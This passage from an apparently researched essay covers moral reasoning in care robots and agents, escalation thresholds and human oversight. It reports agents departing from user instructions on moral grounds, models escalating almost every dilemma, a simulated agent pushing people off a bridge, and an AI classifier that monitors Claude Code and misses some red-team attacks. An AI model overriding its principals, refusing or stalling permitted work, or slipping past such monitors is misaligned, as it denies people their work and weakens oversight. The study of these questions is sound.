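The ranking ignores the size of a risk. If Carla's welfare ranks highest, Hal must wait even if stealing would put her at only a tiny risk. Equal ranking avoids this, but makes the result depend on the number of theories. If stakeholders entered two slightly different versions of the same theory, each could object to the same outcome, and that point of view would count twice.

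The planner can also pursue ordinary goals, such as making money, with a budget that limits how much it may spend on acting morally before reaching them. Without such a budget, Kolker and colleagues point out, an ethical investment system might donate to charity until the business went bankrupt.

This planner weighs each case separately, but it does so before the first action, and somebody has to supply the probabilities. The number of ways a plan can unfold may also grow exponentially as the plan gets longer. The longer version of Hal's problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. A refused tablet could be such a problem, if the home knew how likely each resident was to come to harm.

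### Learning reasons from corrections

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding or penalising the results of its actions. Developers can include moral rewards, but the agent then resolves every moral conflict by comparing the sizes of the rewards. Baum and colleagues instead use rewards to teach the agent its job and Horty's default rules to determine which actions it may take.

Their agent delivers packages in a simple simulated world where a narrow bridge joins two shores. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also knock someone into the water by walking into them on the bridge. It has one rule to wait when someone is on the bridge and another to rescue anyone who is drowning. When a person on the bridge is blocking the way to someone in the water, the agent can't follow both rules.

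The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a moral judge, who comments only when it does wrong. Suppose it has learned both rules but not how to rank them, so it picks one at random and waits while a woman drowns. The judge says it should have rescued her because she was drowning. The agent checks whether it has a rule connecting drowning to rescue, adds one if not, and ranks that rule above those it acted on. A nurse could correct a care robot the same way by saying, "You should have called me, because that was his heart medicine."

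Dargasz built and tested such an agent, with a rule-based program as the judge. In 1,000 runs it delivered the package every time, and it carried out a rescue in all 631 runs in which somebody fell into the water. It pushed somebody off the bridge in all 44 runs where the two duties conflicted and in no others, as it had learned to do from the judge, which ranked rescue higher. Dargasz thinks this ranking is defensible when nobody can tell how long the drowning person has left or how likely a collision is to push the other person in. A human judge with that information might want different answers in different cases, which a fixed ranking of the two rules couldn't provide.

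Dargasz calculated how much weight a single combined reward would have to give moral behaviour to guarantee that the best strategy was also the most ethical one. The weight was 0.53 for an agent that always started from the same position but 3.56 for one that could start anywhere. The higher figure came from a situation in which the agent had almost delivered its package and had to turn back for a rescue. Whoever sets such a weight has to anticipate the situation that will give the agent the strongest incentive to act unethically, whereas an ordering of rules applies however close the agent is to its goal.

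The rules were easy to read, but they didn't fully determine the agent's behaviour, so a supervisor who inspected only the rules would have missed the problems. The judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it and to rescue whoever had fallen in first. The agent had learned from its rewards how to carry out each duty, so it walked onto the bridge behind people without touching them, and rescued whoever was nearest. In one situation it pushed a man in on its way to a rescue and then saved him first.

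Human judges can also contradict each other. If one nurse teaches the robot to put δ₂ above δ₁ and a colleague teaches it the reverse, each rule ranks above the other and the robot no longer has a consistent ordering. Baum and colleagues leave this problem for future research.

### When an agent may leave its task

The bridge agent interrupts its delivery because a rule requires it. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five designs for an agent that may depart from a user's instructions on moral grounds. In the paper's simulation, the user sends a rescue vehicle to collect one particular victim on a 20-by-20 grid, which also contains four other victims and five hazardous areas that the vehicle should avoid. The vehicle can carry two people, and every victim must be picked up within 45 units of time.

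The amoral agent only follows the instruction. The utilitarian agent makes detours to pick up other victims nearby, while the deontic agent avoids hazards but makes no detours. A fourth agent makes detours and avoids hazards. The dutiful agent does the same, but makes at most one detour, and only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran all five on the same 1,000 random scenarios and measured how often each agent completed the assigned rescue, how many victims it saved, how often it entered a hazardous square and how long it took. They did this once with a time penalty for entering hazards and once without. These are the results without the penalty:

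| Agent | Makes detours | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent also saved 1.54 victims per scenario, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Neither entered a hazard. With the penalty, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6 per cent, because its short cuts through hazards now slowed it down. The deontic and dutiful agents stayed at about 81 per cent, and the dutiful agent saved more victims than any other.

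Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making, which an agent doesn't acquire by combining utilitarian and rule-based reasoning. The results show that the extra check helps, but their utilitarian agent is very short-sighted. It adds 50 points for a victim on board and subtracts one for each unit of time, so picking up someone nearby nearly always seems worthwhile. It compares its current score with its score just after the pick-up, and ignores whether the assigned victim will die before it gets back to him. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead would refuse some of those detours without a separate commitment to its task.

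Avoiding hazards also led to fewer rescues. Without the time penalty, the amoral agent completed every assigned rescue and the deontic agent failed in about 189 of the 1,000 scenarios. The simulation recorded each entry into a hazard as a breach but did not model any resulting injury or damage, so the deontic agent left people behind to obey a rule that protected nobody in the simulation. In a real fire the rule might save the vehicle and its passengers, and whoever writes it has to decide how many missed rescues that protection would justify.

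The dutiful design would suit a care robot that finds a woman on the floor while carrying someone's heart tablet, provided it can help her and still deliver the tablet on time. But the robot would also leave her there if helping her meant delivering a vitamin late, because the design considers only whether the robot can still complete its assigned task, not how much that task matters.

### A written text and a model's judgement

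In all these systems, people first convert the case into labels, probabilities or squares on a grid. A language model can read both the case and its moral guidance in ordinary words, although Kilov and colleagues found that some models miss relevant features when a description is cluttered with irrelevant details.

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, argues that a machine should deliberate in words because deliberation can change its understanding of the case. He describes an elder-care robot whose resident, Mr Johnson, has severe cognitive impairment and fights off essential treatment, endangering himself and others. One moral perspective favours sedating him at once, another respecting his autonomy, and a third keeping his trust. The robot settles on minimal sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance. If it had applied weights learned from similar cases, Yaacov argues,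 it might have misunderstood what it was weighing. For example, a resident who seems aggressive may be in pain, in which case the weights for aggression would be wrong.

Deliberation takes time, so Yaacov proposes a slow system that reasons through cases and trains a faster one to act. The faster system would depend on past deliberation, much like the learned weights he criticises, unless it could detect a case that needed more thought. He hasn't built or tested either system. His proposal also includes a fixed, universal minimum standard that excludes some options before any weighing starts.

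AI companies combine fixed limits and judgement in a similar way. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable, that violations are easier to spot and that it is harder for users to argue a model out of following them. But rules don't anticipate every situation, so Anthropic keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as on helping anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties, and leaves most other decisions to the model's judgement.

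Anthropic also worries that a model trained on a narrow rule could learn the wrong general lesson. If developers train a model to always recommend professional help when someone mentions their feelings, even when this doesn't help, the model might learn to protect itself rather than look after people. A care robot trained to report every refusal could learn the same lesson.

Anthropic leaves the model much less room for judgement about human correction. During the current period of AI development, it wants the model to treat not undermining legitimate human oversight as a higher priority than following its wider ethical judgement, because training may have given the model bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing. The model may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it judges to be wrong, but it may not use lies, sabotage or escape to resist correction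 or shutdown.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority. OpenAI's own highest rules come first, and neither the businesses that build on its models nor their users can override them. Instructions from those businesses come next, then instructions from users, and finally default guidelines that businesses or users can change. The model needs judgement to work out what an instruction means and what to do when there isn't one. OpenAI also says the model should not adopt certain goals of its own, including preserving itself, evading shutdown and enforcing morality.

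Suppose a nurse accepts a resident's refusal to take a tablet, and a robot's reasoning favours another reminder. Under either text, the robot could tell her so, but it couldn't hide the tablet in the resident's tea. The rescue vehicles had more freedom to depart from instructions, since they could change course without asking anyone. The robot would still have to judge whose correction is legitimate, because a visitor can also tell it to stop.

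### Predicting and checking the decisions

A supervisor who lets the machine weigh cases can no longer look up what it will do. This problem is least serious when the machine uses default rules. If a home's rules depend on 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a computer could list the robot's decision for each. A language model has no fixed list of facts, and people can word the same refusal in any number of ways, so the staff can test only a sample.

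Certifying a low error rate from a sample takes many cases. To be 95 per cent confident that the robot makes a serious mistake in fewer than one refusal in 10,000, the staff would need to see about 30,000 refusals without a serious mistake. At 4,380 refusals a year, that would take one home nearly seven years, and the staff would have to restart the count if the model was replaced or the text revised. Simulating refusals is quicker, but the simulations are good evidence only if they resemble what real residents say and do.

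The staff also have to check that the robot treats similar cases alike. Dargasz calls this moral robustness, a guarantee that morally significant changes in behaviour are in proportion to morally significant changes in the circumstances. An agent with an ordered set of rules reaches the same conclusion whenever the relevant facts are the same. To test a language model, the staff could change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the resident's name, and check that the answer stays the same. They could then change one that should matter, such as whether he is lucid, and check that the answer changes appropriately.

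The nurses can't compare every decision with every other, because a year of refusals makes about 9.6 million pairs. They could group the refusals by drug, by risk and by whether the resident was lucid, and look for different answers within each group. But that assumes they already know which features matter, and particularists deny that anyone can settle that in advance. When a nurse finds two different answers in the same group, she has to read both records to find out whether the robot was inconsistent or had responded to something her categories leave out.

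## When the machine should stop and ask

A robot that weighs refusals itself can still hand a decision to the nurse when it is likely to make the wrong one, so that she can prevent a mistake instead of finding it in the log. But each call takes her away from someone else, so the home has to decide how sure the robot must be before it acts alone.

### The cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule from two costs. Let *a* be the cost of asking a person and *e* the larger cost of a wrong decision. A right decision costs nothing. If the machine's choice has a probability *p* of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *e*, while asking costs *a* whatever happens. Asking is cheaper when *a* < (1 − *p*) × *e*, which means when

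*p* < 1 − *a*/*e*

If an error is 4 times as bad as asking, the machine should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4, or 75 per cent. If an error is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 95 per cent. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that it should accept a refusal. For a vitamin, where an error is 4 times as bad as asking, the expected harm of accepting the refusal without asking is 0.4 times that of asking, so the robot should accept it. For a heart tablet, where an error is 20 times as bad, the expected harm is twice that of asking, so the robot should ask.

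Whoever sets the ratio weighs the harms in advance by deciding how many needless interruptions are as bad as one mistake about a resident. People can do this without noticing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a medical agent should escalate when its confidence is below 90 per cent, and a text-summarising agent when its confidence is below 50 per cent. By the cost rule, these thresholds imply that a medical error is only 10 times as bad as an unnecessary question, and a bad summary twice as bad. A home that thought one dangerous mistake was as bad as 200 needless calls would need a threshold of 99.5 per cent.

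The rule also assumes that the person who answers is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption for a small language model that can pass its work to a stronger one. If the helper is right with probability *q*, the expected loss from asking is *a* + (1 − *q*) × *e*, and the threshold becomes *q* − *a*/*e*. If a nurse is right 90 per cent of the time, the two thresholds fall from 75 and 95 per cent to 65 and 85 per cent. This calculation does not establish how often supervisors are right when a machine asks them.

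Shaikh adds that a machine may do better to gather more evidence before it decides whether to ask. Suppose the robot is 70 per cent sure about the vitamin. Acting has an expected loss of 1.2 calls and calling the nurse has a loss of 1, so the simple rule favours calling. But the robot could first ask the resident why he refused, which takes a moment of his time, say a loss of 0.1 calls. If his answer is equally likely to raise the robot's confidence to 95 per cent or lower it to 45, the robot will act in the first case and call in the second. The expected loss is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, less than calling straight away.

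### When the answer is slow

So far the rule includes the nurse's time but not the resident's. If *d* is the burden on the resident of waiting for the nurse, the machine should ask only when *p* < 1 − (*a* + *d*)/*e*. In the table below, each minute of waiting adds a tenth of *a* to *d*.

| Wait for an answer | Threshold if an error costs 4 times as much as asking | Threshold if it costs 20 times as much |
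|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 80% |

When the wait is half an hour and errors are minor, the robot should never ask. For a heart tablet, a minute's delay would probably count for more than a tenth of a call, so the figures in the right-hand column would fall faster than they do here.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a software assistant called Friday that was first built without taking delay into account. The researchers gave one to each member of a research group at the University of Southern California to reschedule meetings and volunteer people for presentations. Friday learned from its user's past answers when to decide and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers then made it act by itself after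 five minutes without a reply. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly meeting because the time ran out, and another volunteered its user for a talk he didn't want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Their solution was to plan a sequence in advance instead of a single choice between asking and acting. The machine can ask one person for a limited time, do something that buys more time, ask somebody else, and decide for itself only at the end. For a plan that leaves the decision with one person, the expected value is

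∫ P(*t*) × [Q(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t*

where P(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, Q(*t*) is the expected quality of that answer and W(*t*) is the cost of having waited for it. Longer plans add a term for each stage, and the machine picks the plan with the highest total. A care robot could call the nurse on the floor, tell the resident it will come back in ten minutes, and then page a nurse on another floor. The ten minutes cost him little if he has refused a vitamin. Scerri and colleagues used this method for months in the same office, where it made thousands of decisions that they judged sensible. They also let users forbid particular actions outright, since some people didn't want to rely on the calculation.

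### How language models decide whether to ask

A robot built on a language model may never calculate any of this, but researchers can still measure how often it asks instead of acting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on four tasks with recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

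The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind, for example that lenders had approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. They varied this figure to see how often each model escalated at each level. They then fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time as its implicit threshold. The last column below shows how bad an error would have to be to justify that threshold, found by applying the cost rule in reverse.

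| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times the cost of asking |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No cost is high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No cost is high enough |

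A threshold over 100 per cent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is a mistake, because nobody had told the models how bad an error would be. But a home that installed one of these models without measuring its threshold would adopt a ratio that nobody there had chosen. The home couldn't guess the ratio from the model's developer or size. The smaller GPT-5 model's threshold is 38 points higher than the larger one's, while the smaller Qwen model's threshold is lower than the larger one's.

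The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a type of case, or 66 per cent. Estimates that were close on average could still be far off for particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80 per cent and its true accuracy averaged 78, but the estimate was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

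Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. Suppose the home sets a threshold of 95 per cent for heart tablets and the robot overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points. It will then act alone whenever its true chance of being right is at least 85 per cent. At 85 per cent, the expected harm from acting alone is equivalent to 0.15 × 20 = 3 calls, three times the burden of asking.

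Models can learn to follow the rule more closely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that an error was 4 times as bad as escalating, gave them more room to reason, or did both. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the better choice by that measure.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy figure and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
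| Accuracy figure and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| All three | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Giving Qwen the costs made little difference unless it could also reason about them. The researchers then trained it on worked answers showing how to get the error rate from the accuracy figure, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of asking. After that, it chose correctly almost every time, even about films, which the worked answers had not covered.

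That success depends on the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed it, the trained model made one up, usually between 75 and 85 per cent, and did the arithmetic correctly. It still made the right choice about 84 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 to 68 per cent when the penalty for an error was 4 times the penalty for asking. It had learned to use an estimate of its accuracy but not to make one. A lender can supply the estimate from a million past applications, but that would be much harder for a care home with a few thousand refusals a year, many of them unusual.

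### What it means to ask about every dilemma

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also gave six of the models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online survey that asks people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Content filters excluded the two GPT-5 models. Each of the six escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of the dilemmas, which the researchers interpret as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer.

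There is some evidence for that reading. With the accuracy figure, Qwen3.5-9B matched 61 per cent of the human choices, above its usual threshold of 56. On the other tasks, it would probably have escalated fewer than half of such cases. It escalated 68 per cent of the dilemmas, so the subject seems to have made it more cautious. Llama 3.3 70B escalated almost everything, but its fitted line predicts that it would also escalate more than half of the hotel bookings it was sure of, so its caution about dilemmas is weak evidence that it recognised a moral question.

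The escalation rates also barely followed accuracy. Mixtral 8x7B matched 40 per cent of the human choices without the accuracy figure and 65 per cent with it, yet it escalated slightly more often with it. The experiment can't distinguish a model that asks whenever it reads about people dying from one that recognises how hard the question is, because both would behave like this.

In this experiment, a prediction is "right" if it matches what a recorded person chose. If 70 per cent of people would spare the pedestrians, a model that always predicts the majority's choice will be right only about 70 per cent of the time. A low score may therefore mean that people disagree, not that the model has reasoned badly. A high score may likewise mean only that people agree, which is more worrying for a care home. If its nurses habitually press frightened residents to take their tablets, a robot that predicts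 the nurses well will be highly confident and won't stop to ask.

Asking every time can be rational. At 70 per cent accuracy, it is the better policy whenever an error is more than 3.3 times as bad as having to ask. But an agent that always asks leaves the whole task to humans. In the survey's crashes, it couldn't even get an answer, because the car would hit someone before anyone could reply.

### Reasons to ask that don't depend on confidence

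Even a robot that is confident about what its own staff would do has a reason to ask if people disagree about what is right. Anderson and Anderson think machines shouldn't decide such cases. They designed GenEth to locate the disagreements, which may arise because ethicists notice different features of a case, score the same features differently or give them different weights. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they extend the restriction to whole domains, arguing that people shouldn't let a machine act autonomously at all in a field where there is no consensus about the decisions it might face.

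How many decisions the robot would have to hand over depends on how much disagreement is required. In the Andersons' test, at least one of the five ethicists disagreed with the system on 11 of the 28 questions, though never a majority. The robot would hand over those 11, or 39 per cent, if one dissenter were enough, and none if a majority were required. It also can't poll ethicists while it is caring for a patient, so it can apply the test only to cases resembling those they have already discussed.

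The Andersons' robot doesn't treat disagreement as a separate signal. Its principle ranks notifying like any other action, so the robot fetches a nurse when its duties favour doing so, however certain the case is.

A machine that applies several moral theories could also stop and ask when they conflict. Narayanan (2019) comes close to this with a system that decides when an autonomous vehicle should take over from its driver. One part of the system assesses whether taking control is right, as a matter of duty, and another whether it is good, given the effect on the driver's autonomy. A third part combines the two assessments into a score. In a simulation with 308 samples, the score clearly favoured taking control in 61 and leaving it with the driver in 227. The other 20, or 6.5 per cent, fell into what Narayanan calls a grey state.

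A designer could make the car ask in the grey state, though Narayanan doesn't propose this, and it would be a weak test for moral conflict. Both parts use the same three readings: the distance to the next vehicle, the position in the lane and the speed. Both favour taking control when all three are risky. In the grey cases both gave a middling answer, so these were moderately dangerous situations rather than clashes between duty and consequences. A test for real clashes would make the machine ask too often. A theory that puts autonomy first and one that puts welfare first will disagree nearly every time a patient refuses a heart tablet, and the robot would call the nurse each time they did.

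Irreversibility is easier to check. If the robot wrongly accepts a resident's refusal of a vitamin, it can offer it again tomorrow, but nobody can undo a sedative once the resident has swallowed it. The cost rule covers this if *e* includes the permanent harm. But an overconfident robot will misapply the rule where mistakes matter most, so a home may prefer a flat requirement to ask before any action that staff can't reverse. That requirement still leaves gaps, because waiting can also be irreversible if a drug would have helped only within the next few hours. It also applies to one action at a time, so it would have let Friday delay that meeting 50 times, because each delay was small and easy to undo.

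Novelty matters because a machine estimates its own accuracy from cases like those it has met before. One of the Friday agents cancelled a meeting with the division director after generalising too far from a few examples. A home could have the robot ask about any drug, diagnosis or reason for refusing that isn't in its records, however confident the robot is. The home could write all of these conditions into a normative agenda. Early on almost everything is new, so the nurse gets many calls. These should become rarer as the records grow, but an event that is new to one machine is often new to all of them at once.

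### How many people it takes to answer

Suppose a fleet of machines makes 1,000 decisions an hour and escalates 5 per cent of them. If each of those 50 questions takes two minutes, they need 100 minutes of human work every hour. One person can't keep up, but two could in principle, since they have 120 minutes between them.

Two people would leave the machines waiting, however, because questions don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and the time to answer varies widely around two minutes (an exponential distribution), a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about four and a half minutes before anyone starts on a question. Adding a third person cuts the average wait to 27 seconds. Staffing therefore affects the cost rule, because a longer queue raises the cost of delay and lowers the threshold at which the machines should ask.

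Few operators publish how often their machines ask. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites records in which programming agents escalated between 1 and 3 per cent of the time. At those rates, the example above would require 20 to 60 minutes of human work every hour. Seven driverless-vehicle companies refused to give their figures for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the people who advise the cars remotely.

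One of the seven, the robotaxi company Waymo, has published its staffing figures. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They respond only when a car asks, rather than watching the cars. The fleet gives over 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride on average.

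That is enough only while the questions are spread out. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit lights that day, but the requests came in a burst, the answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions on streets that were already jammed.

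In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though traffic and other causes account for some of these. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended rides 55 minutes later. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

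Each car's question may have been reasonable by itself, but the rule behind it ignored how many other cars were asking. Each question is a greater burden when more cars ask at once. In the staffing example, an event that raised the rate from 5 to 50 per cent would create 1,000 minutes of work an hour and occupy 17 people. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. It can also now tell its cars that a district has lost power, so they ask less often and people make one decision for the whole district instead of hundreds at its junctions.

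### Handing control to someone who isn't ready

A remote assistant sits at a desk expecting questions, but a driver whose car has been driving itself may be looking at her phone. The engineering body SAE International grades automated cars from 0 to 5. At level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take back control when the car alerts her. At level 4, the car must handle the situation itself even if she doesn't respond.

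Control can pass between driver and car in either direction. The six driving cases that the Andersons gave GenEth all concern the car taking over, and none covers when it should give control back. In one, a bale of hay lies ahead and the driver begins to brake, but a vehicle close behind will run into her if she brakes suddenly. The ethicists said the car should take control.

Narayanan proposes letting the car return control once the situation no longer justifies keeping it, out of respect for the driver's autonomy. With his demonstration settings, which designers are free to change, it could do so at almost 80 miles an hour if the other readings were safe enough. All the readings describe the car and the road, so the system could return control when the driving became easy without checking whether the driver was awake.

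Shaikh's version of the cost rule adds a comparison between the machine and the person who would take over. Suppose an error is 20 times as bad as a handover and a distracted driver has a 60 per cent chance of responding correctly. The threshold is then 0.60 − 0.05, or 55 per cent. A car with 70 per cent confidence in its own manoeuvre should keep control, although the simple rule's 95 per cent threshold would require a handover. If the driver is alert and has a 98 per cent chance of responding correctly, the threshold is 93 per cent and the same car should hand over. For both calculations, the car has to estimate the driver's readiness by observing her.

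The car can also improve her chances by warning her early and slowing down to give her more time before it hands over control, as Friday could postpone a meeting while its user made up his mind. If she still doesn't respond, the car needs something safe to do without her. According to a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, several companies design their cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over, when they can't contact a remote assistant in time. The office objects that this assumes a car can find a safe place to stop without the advice it was asking for.

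## What supervisors achieve while the machine acts

A machine that escalates cases determines which ones a person sees. If the robot is wrongly confident that it should accept a refusal, it doesn't call the nurse, so she can't correct the decision. Continuous oversight should solve this problem, because the nurse approves or watches every act.

To prevent a wrong act, a supervisor has to see the facts that make it wrong, recognise the mistake in time and have some way of stopping it. Her overall chance of success is the product of her chances at each stage. Suppose a robot wrongly accepts a refusal, and the nurse supervising it is looking at her screen half the time. The screen shows the decisive fact in 80 per cent of cases, she grasps its importance in 40 per cent of those, and her correction arrives in time in 90 per cent. She then prevents 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144, or about 14 per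 cent, of the robot's mistakes. The figures are invented to illustrate how a supervisor can do fairly well at most stages and still fail to prevent most mistakes.

### Watching for rare failures

Between 1948 and 1950, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. Within half an hour, they became much worse at detecting these rare jumps, according to the blog essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). A nurse who watches a screen for the one refusal that a care robot shouldn't have accepted has much the same task.

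People using an automatic aid also tend to accept its output when they should question it, which is called automation bias. In a flight-simulator experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, an aid warned of problems but occasionally missed one. People with the aid overlooked 41 per cent of the problems it missed, while people without an aid overlooked 3 per cent of the same problems. This suggests that many people with the aid had stopped checking the instruments themselves. It doesn't establish that they did worse overall, because the comparison covers only the problems the aid missed.

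In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related irony. Operators lose practice when a machine takes over their routine work, yet they have to step in when it fails, which tends to be when the work is hardest.

People can also start pressing a confirmation key out of habit. Software faults made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, pause so often that operators routinely pressed a key to continue. Most pauses were harmless, so an operator could learn almost nothing from one. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died.

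### Approving a software agent's commands

Much of the recent evidence comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and by August the company put the figure at 97 per cent. Anthropic attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people who approve requests all day stop paying attention to them.

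If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. Measuring attention requires planting a request that the user ought to refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment that did this. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual requests. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

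Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks any that are irreversible, destructive, or affect resources outside the user's environment. The table below is calculated from the totals and overlaps in ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, a Japanese trade report on the experiment.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
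|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 per cent. If both had to approve each command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. That 5 per cent is only six commands, too few to put much weight on the difference.

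Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers would probably have done better at work. In the test, they had no project of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. According to ITmedia, testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The test setting doesn't explain this decline as easily, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

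Anthropic also re-examined real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also relies on scoring by an AI model.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic still advises users to review high-risk changes, such as those to critical infrastructure, rather than rely on the classifier alone. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In tests with artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the improved classifier missed 7 per cent of the attacks.

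People are more willing to object to a plan than to a command. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. A user can judge the goal stated in a plan without knowing what each command does, but may read a command without understanding it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise concludes from research on Android phones that showing people a permission request doesn't ensure that they understand it. But a user may also reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure how many errors people catch.

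### Stopping an agent and correcting it afterwards

Users who no longer approve each step can still interrupt. A jc-aiwiki summary of an Anthropic study reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and highly experienced users in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of the agent's turns to about 9 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as people stepping in when something looks unusual.

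Experienced users thus seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Their extra interruptions may not mean that they are more vigilant, because a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt the agent to stop it, whereas a user who approves each action can simply refuse a request.

Most corrections come after the machine has acted. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real sessions with programming agents, finds that users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of the time but pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, once the agent had finished its turn. Correcting afterwards works for them because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. A nurse can tell the robot that it should have tried again with the heart tablet, but if the resident needed it two hours ago, her correction mainly helps the next resident.

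### Errors that nothing signals

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when an agent's work looks right. The researchers gave six short programming tasks to each of 36 people who knew some Python. A coding agent wrote each program, and the participant could read it, test it, change it or question the agent before handing it in. The code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made an automatic check fail in two, and contained an error that the check didn't detect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code.

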